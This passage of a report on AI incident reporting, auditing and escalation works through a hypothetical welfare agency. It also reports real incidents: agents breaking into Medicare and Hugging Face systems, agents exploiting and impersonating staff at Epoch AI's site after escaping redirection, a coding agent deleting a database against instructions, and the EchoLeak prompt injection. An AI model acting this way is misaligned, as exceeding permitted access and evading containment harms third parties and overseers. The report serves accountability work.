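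Mandatory reporting is most useful for information that companies hold and would rather not share, such as logs and test results. But companies have to report only what the legal definition covers. The European Commission's draft guidance notes that the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" but not an "incident", and does not require incidents that aren't serious to be reported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act may not cover even some serious events. An incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but future ones may not be.

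Voluntary reports can cover events outside the definition of a reportable incident, but CSET found that voluntary reporting in US health care had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Members of the public can report harms that the company has not noticed, though they can seldom explain the cause.

CSET therefore recommends a hybrid of all three, with common data standards and an independent agency to investigate the most significant incidents. This is a sound recommendation because each kind of reporter knows something the others do not. However, reports of one event may arrive by different routes and be mistaken for reports of several events. A shared incident number would help, provided someone has the job of matching the reports.

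People disagree more about how much reporting to make compulsory. Dixon and Frase would require reports of incidents and near misses, but keep reporting voluntary for unsafe conditions that have not yet led to an event. A wider duty means more work for companies and for the officials who read the reports. But a narrower one can miss harms that are serious only in aggregate, such as late benefit payments, each of which would hardly count as a serious incident. A duty to publish suspension and complaint rates for each group might address this better than a lower threshold for individual reports, since nobody would have to decide how serious a single late payment was.

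### Reporting flaws in general-purpose AI

A flaw is a fault in a system that could lead to an incident, whether or not it already has. Flaws matter especially in general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, because thousands of products may depend on the same model.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes borrowing more from cybersecurity. It recommends a standard flaw report, so that companies can reproduce and sort problems quickly. It also recommends that developers run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legally protect researchers who follow the rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to every developer it might concern.

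Some AI developers already have ways to report problems. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that eight clearly described bug bounties and six a reporting channel. Many of these routes were for security researchers, customers or employees, so someone whose landlord used a chatbot to reject her rental application would struggle to find the right one. Companies may do more than these documents disclose.

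Flaw reports suit people who can run a prompt again and show that it still fails, which a claimant cannot do. If the invented agency used a general-purpose model to draft its letters, it would have to turn the claimant's complaint into a flaw report. Someone there would reproduce the bad letter with made-up details, remove anything that identified her, and send the report to the developer. Buyers of AI systems should make this part of someone's job, or the developer will probably never learn of the complaint.

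The EU has a separate route for reporting serious incidents. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission published a reporting form in November 2025 for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for models that could do damage on the largest scale.

### What the public databases collect

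People who get no answer from an organisation can try to have the incident added to a public database. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository.

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. Volunteers and other contributors find most of the material in the press, and editors approve each report and link it by hand to an incident. The data that Russo and colleagues used contained 3,805 reports on 815 incidents, or nearly five per incident. By September 2026, the database had reached incident number 1,697. The date an incident is added can depend on when a contributor comes across it. One entry that September concerned an Australian patient whose doctor's AI note-taker had falsely recorded that she used psychedelic mushrooms, a case that a national broadcaster had covered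 in August. Another concerned a Kansas police lieutenant who had used licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife, which local television had reported in October 2022.

The OECD's monitor takes its cases from news outlets that it judges reputable by their web traffic. Perset and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it would later accept submissions from the public. The AIAAIC Repository already accepts public submissions. Its editors select cases by hand and include controversies as well as incidents, but its definition of an incident requires an event that "becomes public".

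All three therefore depend heavily on publicity. They are likely to miss harms that people keep private, that are too small to make the news, or that nobody has connected to an AI system. People who speak a minority language or fear the authorities are less likely to talk to a reporter. The invented agency could wrongly suspend hundreds of claims a year without appearing in any of the databases.

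Specialised collections can leave out whole types of system. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of events involving AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools or machines. Its rules exclude conventional models that decide eligibility, so the agency's model would not qualify.

Kumar and colleagues also show why nobody should calculate a failure rate from a catalogue like this. A generative AI agent had acted in 336 of their records, and 24% of those involved actual harm. When they removed the ten largest sources, the figure rose to 40%, because several of those sources mostly published researchers' demonstrations, in which nobody gets hurt. Agreement between databases can also mislead, because they may share records. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, for example, reclassifies records from the AI Incident Database instead of finding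 its own.

The databases are a good place for auditors to look up how similar systems have failed, but an empty search result is not evidence that a system is safe.

### Sixty complaints at the invented agency

Suppose the invented agency receives 60 complaints about its 2,000 suspensions in a year, before it improves its channel.

| | First language not English | First language English |
|---|---|---|
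| Claims | 8,000 | 32,000 |
| Suspensions | 800 (10%) | 1,200 (3.75%) |
| Complaints | 12 | 48 |
| Complaints per 1,000 claims | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Complaints as a share of suspensions | 1.5% | 4% |

The model suspends the other group's claims at nearly three times the rate for English speakers. But a manager who counts complaints will see four times as many from English speakers and may start the investigation there. Dividing complaints by claims also makes the groups appear to be treated equally, because both make 1.5 complaints per 1,000 claims.

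The groups differ in how often people complain once the agency has suspended their claim. If the first group had complained at the same 4% rate as the other, it would have made 32 complaints instead of 12. That is still fewer than the other group's 48, because the first group is much smaller. Even if the channel had worked equally well for everyone, the raw count would therefore have made the larger group look worse affected. Complaints per 1,000 claims would have been 4 for the first group and 1.5 for the other, which matches the gap in suspension rates.

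The 1.5% could mean that people were afraid or could not read the letter. But charity advisers may also have solved some problems before anyone complained, or more of the suspensions in that group may have been correct. The agency can find out whether more were correct by rechecking a random sample of suspensions. To learn about the channel, it could phone 50 people from each group who did not complain and ask whether they knew they could.

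If the new channel raises the first group's rate to 4%, total complaints will rise from 60 to 80 without any change in the model. The agency should warn its board about this before the channel opens. Otherwise the board may see the one-third increase as a failure, and managers will have a reason to make the form harder to find.

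## Investigating harm across the life of a system

When a claimant complains that her payments have stopped, the cause may be years old, such as a decision to train the model on unreliable case files. An auditor looking for such causes has to examine each stage of the system's life, from the decision to build it to its shutdown. Someone investigating a single complaint works backwards from the harm but needs mostly the same records.

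Public auditors have written checklists that help establish whether anyone was supposed to prevent a harm. The *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework* from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists documents to collect and people to interview. The UK's National Audit Office and five other national audit offices have catalogued the controls that auditors should expect to find. These checklists are less useful for finding harms that nobody expected.

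### Where harm can enter

An agency can do harm by automating something it should have left alone, as Amsterdam's Participation Council argued about scoring every welfare applicant. GAO tells auditors to check whether a system works better than the conventional method, and whether each risk existed before the system did. At the invented agency, auditors would ask how often caseworkers wrongly suspended claims before the agency adopted the model, because without that rate nobody can show that the model improved anything.

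Data can carry old mistakes into a new model. Suppose the agency wrongly suspends a claim and the claimant never complains. Her file still records the suspension as justified, and a model trained on that file will be more likely to suspend the claims of people like her. Under-reporting therefore distorts the training data as well as the complaint count. An auditor should ask how the agency decided that each past suspension was correct.

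The design stage includes decisions outside the model, such as the score at which the agency suspends a claim, the wording of the letter, and the deadline for replying. Minutes of those decisions are often more useful than a polished specification because they may record the alternatives that the designers rejected. If managers chose the suspension threshold to give the fraud team about 2,000 cases a year, the threshold reflects the team's staffing more than the likelihood that a claim is wrong.

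Tests can miss harms that nobody thought to measure. Raji and colleagues point out that the US standards institute, NIST, tested facial recognition products for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. After an outside audit drew attention to the problem, the software was found to misidentify Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Tests of AI agents can have a similar gap. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry of agent incidents with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases that all involve an attacker. The registry's 487 records include 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

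After deployment, harm may come from how busy staff use the model. A caseworker who approves 200 suspensions in a row and rejects none is probably not checking them. The fault may also lie in connected software, such as the program that prints the letters. INTOSAI Journal's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* notes that models tend to be part of larger IT systems, so auditors need to examine those too.

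Updates can break a system that worked. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model behind ChatGPT, and it began to encourage some users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update by April 29, after users complained online (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*). The company later suggested that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, might have caused the problem together. If so, testing each change separately would not have caught it. Even a very small update can cause problems. In May 2025 a change to the standing instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses both cases to show how a developer's choices can cause a whole class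 of incidents.

Withdrawal of a system gets less attention, and the last area listed in the National Audit Office's catalogue is live operation. Switching off the invented agency's model would not restart any payments. Old scores might stay in claim files, and caseworkers could keep relying on them. The supplier might also delete the logs that claimants need for an appeal.

| Stage | Records to ask for | People to interview |
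|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | Business case, alternatives, earlier error rate, supplier's contract | The manager who approved it, anyone who objected |
| Data | Sources and dates, how staff labelled cases, gaps by group | Caseworkers who wrote the files, data scientists |
| Design | Specification, minutes on variables and threshold, drafts of the letter | Designers, lawyers, the letter's author |
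| Testing | Dated test plan, all results by group, including abandoned tests | Testers, anyone who advised against release |
| Deployment | Staff instructions, screenshots, share of suspensions that caseworkers reject | Caseworkers, claimants, charity advisers |
| Updates | Change log, tests after each change, names of approvers | Engineers, the supplier, help desk staff |
| Withdrawal | Open cases, money owed, deletion schedule, places that still hold scores | Records manager, caseworkers, claimants with open cases |

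An agency that buys a model may have no right to inspect it, so GAO advises buyers to secure access to the data, model and parameters when they sign the contract.

Auditors should choose the interviewees themselves. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of audits in which the accounting firm PwC missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. GAO's framework recommends engaging with people whom a system may affect, but its list of possible interviewees stops at civil liberties advocates and users. An auditor who kept to that list at the invented agency would meet caseworkers but might never meet a claimant.

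### Investigating one report

Suppose an agency suspends a woman's claim on April 28. On May 20, she reports that her money has stopped and she doesn't know why.

The investigator's first job is to stop anyone from deleting the evidence. Ezell and colleagues note that the AI company Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If the agency's supplier had the same rule, the investigator would have eight days left. She should save the score and the inputs, the letter as the claimant received it, the caseworker's notes and the phone records. She also needs a copy of the model version that scored this claim, because the agency has been running an updated one since May 6. Settings can change too, so she should record that in April the agency suspended any claim scoring 70 or more.

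She can now reconstruct the decision. The claimant had entered one week's pay, €210, in a box for monthly income. Her tax record showed about €900 a month, so she appeared to be hiding most of her earnings, and the model gave her claim a score of 78. A caseworker approved the suspension 40 seconds after opening the file. The agency sent a letter in English asking for payslips within 14 days, and none arrived.

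To check this account, the investigator reruns the April version with the same inputs and gets 78. She then changes only the income, to €900, and the score drops to 22, so the income entry made the difference. This check is harder with a generative model, which can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a fault appears in 10% of runs, 20 runs will miss it about 12% of the time (0.9^20), so failing to reproduce a harm is weak evidence that it never happened.

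Next she searches for claims where the declared income is about a quarter of the income on the tax record, to find other people who made the same mistake. Suppose she finds 90 among the year's suspensions, 70 of them from people whose first language is not English. She should also search the claims that the agency kept paying, to check whether caseworkers tended to phone English speakers about the mistake and suspend everyone else. If they did, correcting the form would fix only part of the problem.

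Asking whether the model was at fault is less useful than asking, for each possible cause, whether the claimant would have kept her money without it. The supplier can truthfully say that the model worked as specified, and the caseworker can truthfully say that she followed her instructions. A clearer box on the form or a more careful check by the caseworker would probably have prevented the loss. A translated letter might have got the payment restarted within days. The model's designers also share some responsibility, because a monthly income that looks about four times too low is an obvious sign of a weekly figure, and the software could have asked for confirmation. Sidhu and colleagues describe fault-tree analysis as one way to investigate AI incidents. The investigator puts the harm at the top of a diagram and works down through the combinations of events that could have produced it, which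 makes it harder to stop at the first plausible cause.

Finally, the investigator goes through her findings with the claimant, in the claimant's language. The claimant says she phoned twice before the deadline and gave up after half an hour on hold. The phone system logs only answered calls, so the records did not include hers. The investigator adds the phone queue to the causes. If they still disagree about something, the final report should include the claimant's version.

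### Incidents involving AI agents

An AI agent may take dozens of steps between an instruction and a result, and an investigator has to find out which of them went wrong. Ezell and colleagues borrow from the study of human error in aviation and other industries, and sort the causes into three types:

- System factors are choices by developers that apply wherever the agent runs. They include the training and feedback data, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
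- Contextual factors belong to the particular job. The task may be vague, a tool may be unavailable, or a web page may contain hidden instructions from an attacker.
- Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent then does. It may overlook an input, misinterpret it, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one badly. The term describes behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

System and contextual factors make cognitive errors more likely, and those errors lead directly to the incident. Suppose the invented agency uses an agent to collect payslips by email and close a claim if none arrive. A claimant sends a photograph of her payslip, and the agent cannot open it and closes her claim. The contextual factor is a tool that can't read photographs. The system factor is scaffolding that failed to pass on the error message. The cognitive error is treating an unread payslip as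 a missing one. Each suggests a different repair, and an investigator who concluded only that the agent made a mistake would miss all three.

The framework needs three kinds of records. Activity logs contain the prompts, the information the agent retrieved, its written reasoning, its actions and the time of each. System documentation covers the exact version of the system, its settings and a log of changes. Tool records cover the tools' versions, the permissions they gave the agent and any errors. Investigators of a serious incident may also need access to the model. The user's prompt and the retrieved information help identify contextual factors, while change logs help identify system factors. The agent's written reasoning can be relevant to all three types of cause, but it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer, so investigators should check it against the agent's actions.

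Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot. Researchers showed in 2025 that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot leak confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. Outsiders can tell from public information that the email was a contextual factor and that Copilot's filters failed. They can't tell whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's own or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. They also can't judge how well the fix works without the logs and the details of the patch.

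Complete logs are a privacy risk because they can include everything a user typed. Under the framework, incident reports would contain edited logs, and investigators could get the full ones on request. That seems reasonable, but some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, which may make a thorough investigation impossible. Ezell and colleagues also work through only one case in detail, so it is unclear whether two investigators using the framework would agree on an incident's causes.

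### Reviewing files at the invented agency

To estimate how many wrongful suspensions went unreported, the hypothetical agency picks 200 suspensions at random from each language group and has reviewers recheck them without seeing the model's score.

| | First language not English | First language English |
|---|---|---|
| Suspensions in the year | 800 | 1,200 |
| Files reviewed | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong | 60 (30%) | 20 (10%) |
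| Estimated wrongful suspensions | 30% of 800 = 240 | 10% of 1,200 = 120 |
| 95% range | about 190 to 290 | about 70 to 170 |
| Complaints | 12 | 48 |
| Share reported, if every complaint was justified | 12 ÷ 240 = 5% | 48 ÷ 120 = 40% |

The ranges allow for the luck of the draw. For a share p in a sample of n files, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, and the 95% range extends about two standard errors either way. For the first group, that is the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200, or 3.2 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 24% to 36%. For the English speakers the standard error is 2.1 points and the range is 6% to 14%. (The true ranges are slightly narrower, because the samples cover a fair share of all the suspensions.)

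Because of this uncertainty, the reporting rate could be anywhere from 4% to 6% for the first group and from 28% to 69% for English speakers. Even if the true rates were 6% and 28%, English speakers would have been more than four times as likely to report a wrongful suspension.

The agency wrongly suspended 3% of claims from people whose first language is not English (240 of 8,000), eight times the rate for native English speakers (0.375%, or 120 of 32,000). In the same year, both groups made 1.5 complaints per 1,000 claims.

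Mistakes still explain less than half of the gap in suspension rates. Without them, the agency would have suspended 7% of the first group's claims and 3.4% of the English speakers'. The remaining gap may reflect a real difference in the claims, or the model may fail to flag the same problems in English speakers' claims. To find out, the agency would have to review a sample of the claims it paid.

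The 30% could also be too low, because a reviewer sees only what is in the file. A suspension can look correct if the claimant never understood that she should send a payslip. Phoning some of the people whose suspensions passed the review would help find such cases. The 40% could be too high, since some complaints may have been unjustified. If 12 of the English speakers' 48 complaints were unjustified, their reporting rate would be 30%. There are only 60 complaints in total, so the agency can investigate every one.

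The review also gives the agency an obligation to check the remaining files. It found 80 people whose payments the agency wrongly stopped, and the estimates imply about 280 more among the 1,600 files that nobody has reopened. At half an hour a file, checking them all would take 800 hours. That is a lot of work, but now that the agency has seen these figures, it should not wait for those people to complain.

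### Using reports to choose the next audit

A regulator responsible for dozens of systems cannot review the files for every one. Raji and colleagues propose a national incident reporting system through which outsiders could file complaints about algorithms. Regulators would look for systems that attract repeated complaints, then hire third-party auditors to inspect them or offer bounties for inspections. There is some evidence that this would work. In one study they cite, complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes would perform at later inspections.

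Dai and colleagues add that whoever collects the reports should set rules for which patterns lead to which actions. A hospital might find from its clinicians' reports that an AI note-taker makes errors with medicines that patients take on a schedule. It could then warn its staff and send the evidence to the supplier. It is best to write the rules before the reports arrive, because otherwise managers who don't want an audit can always ask for more evidence.

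Reports can also show which group to examine. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the people the system handles, and repeats the test whenever a report arrives. Testing many groups repeatedly would normally produce false alarms, so the method uses a stricter threshold to limit the chance of ever flagging a group by mistake. The researchers tried it on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. At its most sensitive setting, the method flagged men aged 18 to 29 before the end of March 2021, after 34 to 69 reports depending on the version of the test. The researchers had the advantage of knowing which side effect to look for. The method also tends to flag larger groups sooner, so harm to speakers of a rare language could take a long time to detect.

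At the invented agency, this comparison finds nothing. People whose first language is not English make 20% of the claims and 20% of the complaints. The mathematics does allow a correction for groups that report less:

relative risk = (share of reports ÷ share of claims) ÷ (group's reporting rate ÷ average reporting rate)

The first bracket is 20% ÷ 20%, or 1. The group reports 5% of its wrongful suspensions, and the average reporting rate is 60 out of 360, or 16.7%, so the second bracket is 0.3. Dividing 1 by 0.3 gives a relative risk of 3.3. The file review confirms this, since the agency wrongly suspended 3% of the group's claims and 0.9% of all claims, which is also a ratio of 3.3.

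An auditor who has not reviewed files can still estimate the minimum harm a group suffers by assuming a limit on how readily any group reports it. If no group reports harm more than 25% more readily than average, a group with 1.75 times its expected share of reports must suffer at least 1.4 times the average harm (1.75 ÷ 1.25). This guards against mistaking a vocal group for a badly harmed one. It can't identify a harmed group that rarely complains, because that requires an estimate of how often the group reports harm.

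A simpler correction gives each complaint a weight. Each complaint from the first group represents 20 wrongful suspensions (240 ÷ 12), and each complaint from English speakers represents 2.5 (120 ÷ 48). Such weights go out of date quickly. If a translated form raised the first group's complaints from 12 to 32, the old weight would imply 640 wrongful suspensions out of 800, even though the model had not changed. The agency should repeat the file review after any major change to the channel.

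Duplicate reports offer another way to estimate reporting rates. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied reports of problems with New York's street trees. A low count could mean few fallen trees or few people reporting them. The first report of a fallen tree establishes that it exists, and the rate of further reports before an inspector arrives shows how readily people there report. If ten trees attract 20 further reports over a combined 100 days, the rate is 0.2 a day, and a newly fallen tree will wait five days on average for its first report. People in downtown Manhattan reported problems at three times the rate of people in Queens, even after Liu and colleagues allowed for differences in the problems.

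This would not work for a wrongful suspension, which usually only one household knows about. It could work for a fault that many claimants encounter, such as a broken upload page. Disadvantaged groups do not always report less, so it is better to measure how much each group reports than to assume it. Raji and colleagues cite research on complaints to the US consumer finance regulator in which early complaints, if anything, came more from minority neighbourhoods.

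Regulators should not choose every audit on the basis of complaints, since the worst systems may attract none. They could reserve some audits for systems chosen at random, as the US telecommunications regulator's scheme does for certified products already on the market. A file review like the invented agency's takes about 200 hours for 400 files, which is a fairly small amount of work for checking a system that nobody has complained about.

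## Escalating a report inside and outside the organisation

A file review can show that the invented agency wrongly suspends about 360 claims a year, but the reviewers can't switch off the model or repay anyone, so they have to get the finding to somebody who can. Each week of delay adds about seven more wrongful suspensions.

### Deciding what is urgent

Triage depends on how badly the person is hurt, how many others could have the same problem, whether the agency can fix it later, and whether the harm is still going on. Georgetown's CSET splits these into seven factors, which the conference slides *Operationalizing AI Governance Before the Incident* list as level, population, distribution, remediability, duration, frequency and optionality. The invented agency can leave out optionality, which is whether people could have avoided the system, because benefit claimants never can.

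| | Routine | Urgent | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Payment a few days late | Claimant will miss the rent | No money for food or medicine |
| Reach | One claim | Several claims with the same cause | A whole group, or every claim of one type |
| Reversibility | Back payment covers it | Back payment plus late fees | Eviction |
| Continuing? | It has stopped | Nobody knows | New cases every week |

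The worst answer should decide the rating. Averaging hides emergencies, even though it looks more scientific. If answers score from one point for routine to three for critical, a claimant who can't buy food but whose case is otherwise isolated and fixable scores 3, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 1.5. A short delay that affects several people and may or may not have ended scores 1, 2, 1 and 2, also an average of 1.5. Using the worst answer does mean that more reports are marked critical. That would overwhelm a company with millions of users, but the invented agency gets 60 to 80 complaints a year.

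Rating the claimant's case and the possible pattern separately also helps. Her case becomes routine once the agency restarts her payments. With a single rating, someone would close the file then, even if the same fault was still stopping other people's payments.

Organisations mostly have to invent their own ratings. Sidhu and colleagues found no standard way of classifying AI incidents, which makes it hard to compare how companies triage them. The voluntary *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, tells developers of AI agents to set severity scores for incidents and near misses, but lists the scores themselves as future work.

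### Harms too small to rate

The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* is a public scale for incidents that have already reached the press. It rates every incident in the AI Incident Database for 13 kinds of harm, such as physical harm, financial loss and violations of human rights, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten of the categories come from CSET's work, and the tracker's team added psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A language model assigns the ratings. The team reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but still advises treating the patterns as indicative. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a large number of negligible ratings may mean only that journalists didn't ask about that harm.

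According to the tracker's description of the scale, it rates individual incidents and therefore misses diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. The invented agency has the same problem. If a wrongful suspension costs a household €600 a month for two months, the €1,200 loss would rank low on any scale that also has to cover catastrophes. All 360 wrongful suspensions together would take €432,000 from people who had very little to begin with, but no single report would show that total.

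Automatic escalation would work better here if it were based on the agency's own records rather than on a set number of similar reports, say five in 30 days. Claimants whose first language is not English made 12 complaints all year, an average of one a month, so the group with most of the wrongful suspensions would probably never reach that threshold. If the agency had to refer any group with at least twice another group's suspension rate to a senior official, the gap between 10% and 3.75% would have triggered a referral without a single complaint.

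### The ladder

An escalation ladder is a written list of who has to act on a report, how long they have, what they can stop, and where the report goes if they do nothing. This one would suit the invented agency.

| Level | Who must act | Time limit | What they can stop | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complaints officer | 1 working day | One suspension; can also make an emergency payment | Claims manager takes the case |
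| 2 | Claims manager | 2 working days | All suspensions with the same cause | Report goes to level 3 |
| 3 | Senior official responsible for the model | 3 working days | The model | New suspensions stop until the official signs to restart them |
| 4 | Chief executive and board | 5 working days | The whole project, including the supplier's contract | Auditor may go to the regulator |
| 5 | Regulator or ombudsman | Set by law | Depends on its powers | Claimants go to court, auditor publishes |

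How quickly the complaints officer acts depends on the rating of the claimant's case. The pattern's rating sets the level at which the report starts, which is level 2 for an urgent pattern and level 3 for a critical one.

Organisations are most likely to be vague in the column on what people can stop. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that people can intervene only if they understand the problem and have the power to act on it. Giving them responsibility without that power creates an illusion of human control. A complaints officer who can log a report but can't restart a payment is in this position, and will probably be blamed.

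It also has to be technically possible to stop a system or part of it. In *Faulty Intelligence*, the law firm Kilpatrick advises setting up controls for the first hour in advance, including a switch to human review and a way to disable individual features. For the invented agency, this means having caseworkers who still know how to check a claim without a score. The plan should also be short. The City of San José, which has an incident response plan for its own AI systems, tells staff to keep it simple and up to date so that teams can use it.

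Managers will object to the automatic stop at level 3, and they have a case. The model suspends about 38 claims in an average week. If the file review is right, about 31 of those suspensions are justified, so a full stop would spare seven households a wrongful suspension each week, but the agency would keep paying 31 claims it should have suspended. However, the agency can reclaim at least some of an overpayment, and it can't undo an eviction. The official can also avoid the stop by answering. If nobody at any level replied, new suspensions would end after six working days, by which time the model would have wrongly stopped payments to about eight more people.

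A narrow pause is usually better than a full one. In the case of the woman who entered her weekly pay in a box for monthly income, the complaints officer sees that her rent is due, makes an emergency payment the same day and restarts her claim within three days. The investigator takes the 90 similar suspensions to the claims manager, who can stop just the suspensions made for that reason. There are fewer than two of these a week and most are probably mistakes, so the pause has almost no downside.

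Suppose the senior official responds to the file review by saying that the model is working as specified. Silence would have triggered the automatic stop, but this inadequate reply does not, so the ladder also needs a rule for refusals. Whoever made the finding should be able to send it up a level if the reply lets the harm continue or gives no reason for doing so. The board then receives one page with the review's estimate and a request to decide, by a set date, whether to pause the model and whether to spend 800 hours rechecking the remaining files.

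### Ninety-two days in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the safeguards usual in public models, to research medical spending. It turned to the Medicare portal after failing to get into another health agency's data. It reached both public and non-public files, according to Coker (2026) in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

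| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaches the portal | |
| August 12 at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | Up to 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | At least 29 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 9 |

The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He was right about the 29 days when OpenAI knew about the breach and the Australians didn't. But the longest delay came before anyone at OpenAI had noticed the breach, which the company found only in a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

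A deadline for notifying the government would have shortened only the delay after the incident was discovered. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Under such a rule, the Australian government would have known by August 13, four weeks sooner. The agent's visit would still have gone unnoticed for up to 54 days, and only better monitoring could have shortened that period.

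The government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. It described a "security vulnerability", as emails to such an inbox normally do, and staff spent the next few days checking that the flaw was real. Checking was sensible, but the email also disclosed that an AI model had already used the flaw to read internal files, and staff could easily have sent senior officials an unconfirmed warning on the first day. A company that has caused an incident should telephone a named person, and an agency should have a rule that staff handle any report of an actual break-in before other reports.

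People on both sides might have treated the matter as less than urgent because the severity looked low, since OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information. Asking whether harm was continuing would have led to a different rating, because the flaw presumably stayed open for about 12 weeks to anyone else who found it.

After OpenAI's agents broke into servers at the AI platform Hugging Face, the company said it would tighten its incident response plan, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

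### When the evaluators cause the incident

Auditors can also cause harm. In October 2026 the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs was testing how AI agents behave when given an impossible task and told never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on AI, where they tried to exploit the site and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they got back to the real one twice. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) counts three events and reports that the agents accessed no private data.

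Trajectory and Epoch published their accounts on the same day. Trajectory's disclosed an embarrassing gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Absences like this are a common way for escalation to fail. Each level needs a named deputy, and a report should move up a level when the response deadline passes, whether or not anyone knows why the person hasn't replied.

Epoch proposed three minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before testing, active monitoring during it, and full reporting afterwards. Monitoring would have helped most in this case. Consent is hard to apply because an agent that leaves its task can end up on a website whose owner was never asked. An evaluator could instead get consent from the owners of the systems it plans to use and block access to everything else, but it would still need monitoring to check that the block works.

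Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, notes that no law made either organisation publish, and argues that each behaved well because it knew the other would publish. He accepts that two reports are little evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. A further limit is that fear of the other side's report does little to discipline an organisation whose victims have no records. Epoch runs its own website, so it could examine what had happened there and publish an account that Trajectory couldn't ignore, whereas a claimant at the invented agency has only one letter.

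A full report should include how many tests went normally. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, did this after agents exceeded the limits of its own tests in July 2026. It disclosed 19 cases in 10 of 122 runs, and explained that most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Readers who saw only the figure of 19 would have thought the problem was much more widespread.

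### When the auditee does nothing

An auditor's options depend heavily on what the contract allowed before anyone found a problem. Afterwards the auditee has no reason to agree to anything. A second-party auditor should ask for these terms at the start:

- a named board member who receives serious findings directly from the auditor
- a written answer to each finding within a fixed time, with reasons for any refusal
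- permission to tell a regulator about serious continuing harm, despite any confidentiality clause
- the right to publish a summary if the auditee misses its deadline or misdescribes the results
- full payment whatever the findings, and a right to tell the board why if management ends the contract early

These terms protect the current audit, but the auditor still hopes to be hired for the next one. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has drawn up minimum conditions for independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that these conditions can't deal with the use of future access to influence present evaluations. In his example, an evaluator worries that anything short of a glowing report will mean no more invitations. The invented agency could reduce this pressure by appointing its auditor for a single fixed term of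 several years and having somebody outside management choose the successor.

Going to the board is the mildest step, and it is often sufficient because directors may never have heard of the problem. The auditor should ask the board to make a decision and record it in the minutes. Once the minutes show that directors knew about 360 wrongful suspensions, they can't later claim they didn't know, and a regulator or judge will know which records to request.

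**Publication.** A contractor can publish only if the contract allows it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a document on the Canadian innovation department's website, proposes as much transparency as possible by default, with enough detail for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits. At the invented agency, the exceptions would be claimants' personal details and any flaw a thief could use. The auditor can fairly give the agency ten working days to correct factual errors before publication, but not the right to approve the text. An auditor who tested the system without permission still faces the usual legal risks.

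The difficulty in reporting to a regulator is choosing which one. Wrongful suspensions might interest a data protection authority, an equality body or a welfare ombudsman, and each could reasonably assume that another is handling them. The auditor should write to all of them, name the others in the letter and attach the evidence in a form that an official can follow without knowing the model. Some laws also set deadlines for the organisation's own reports.

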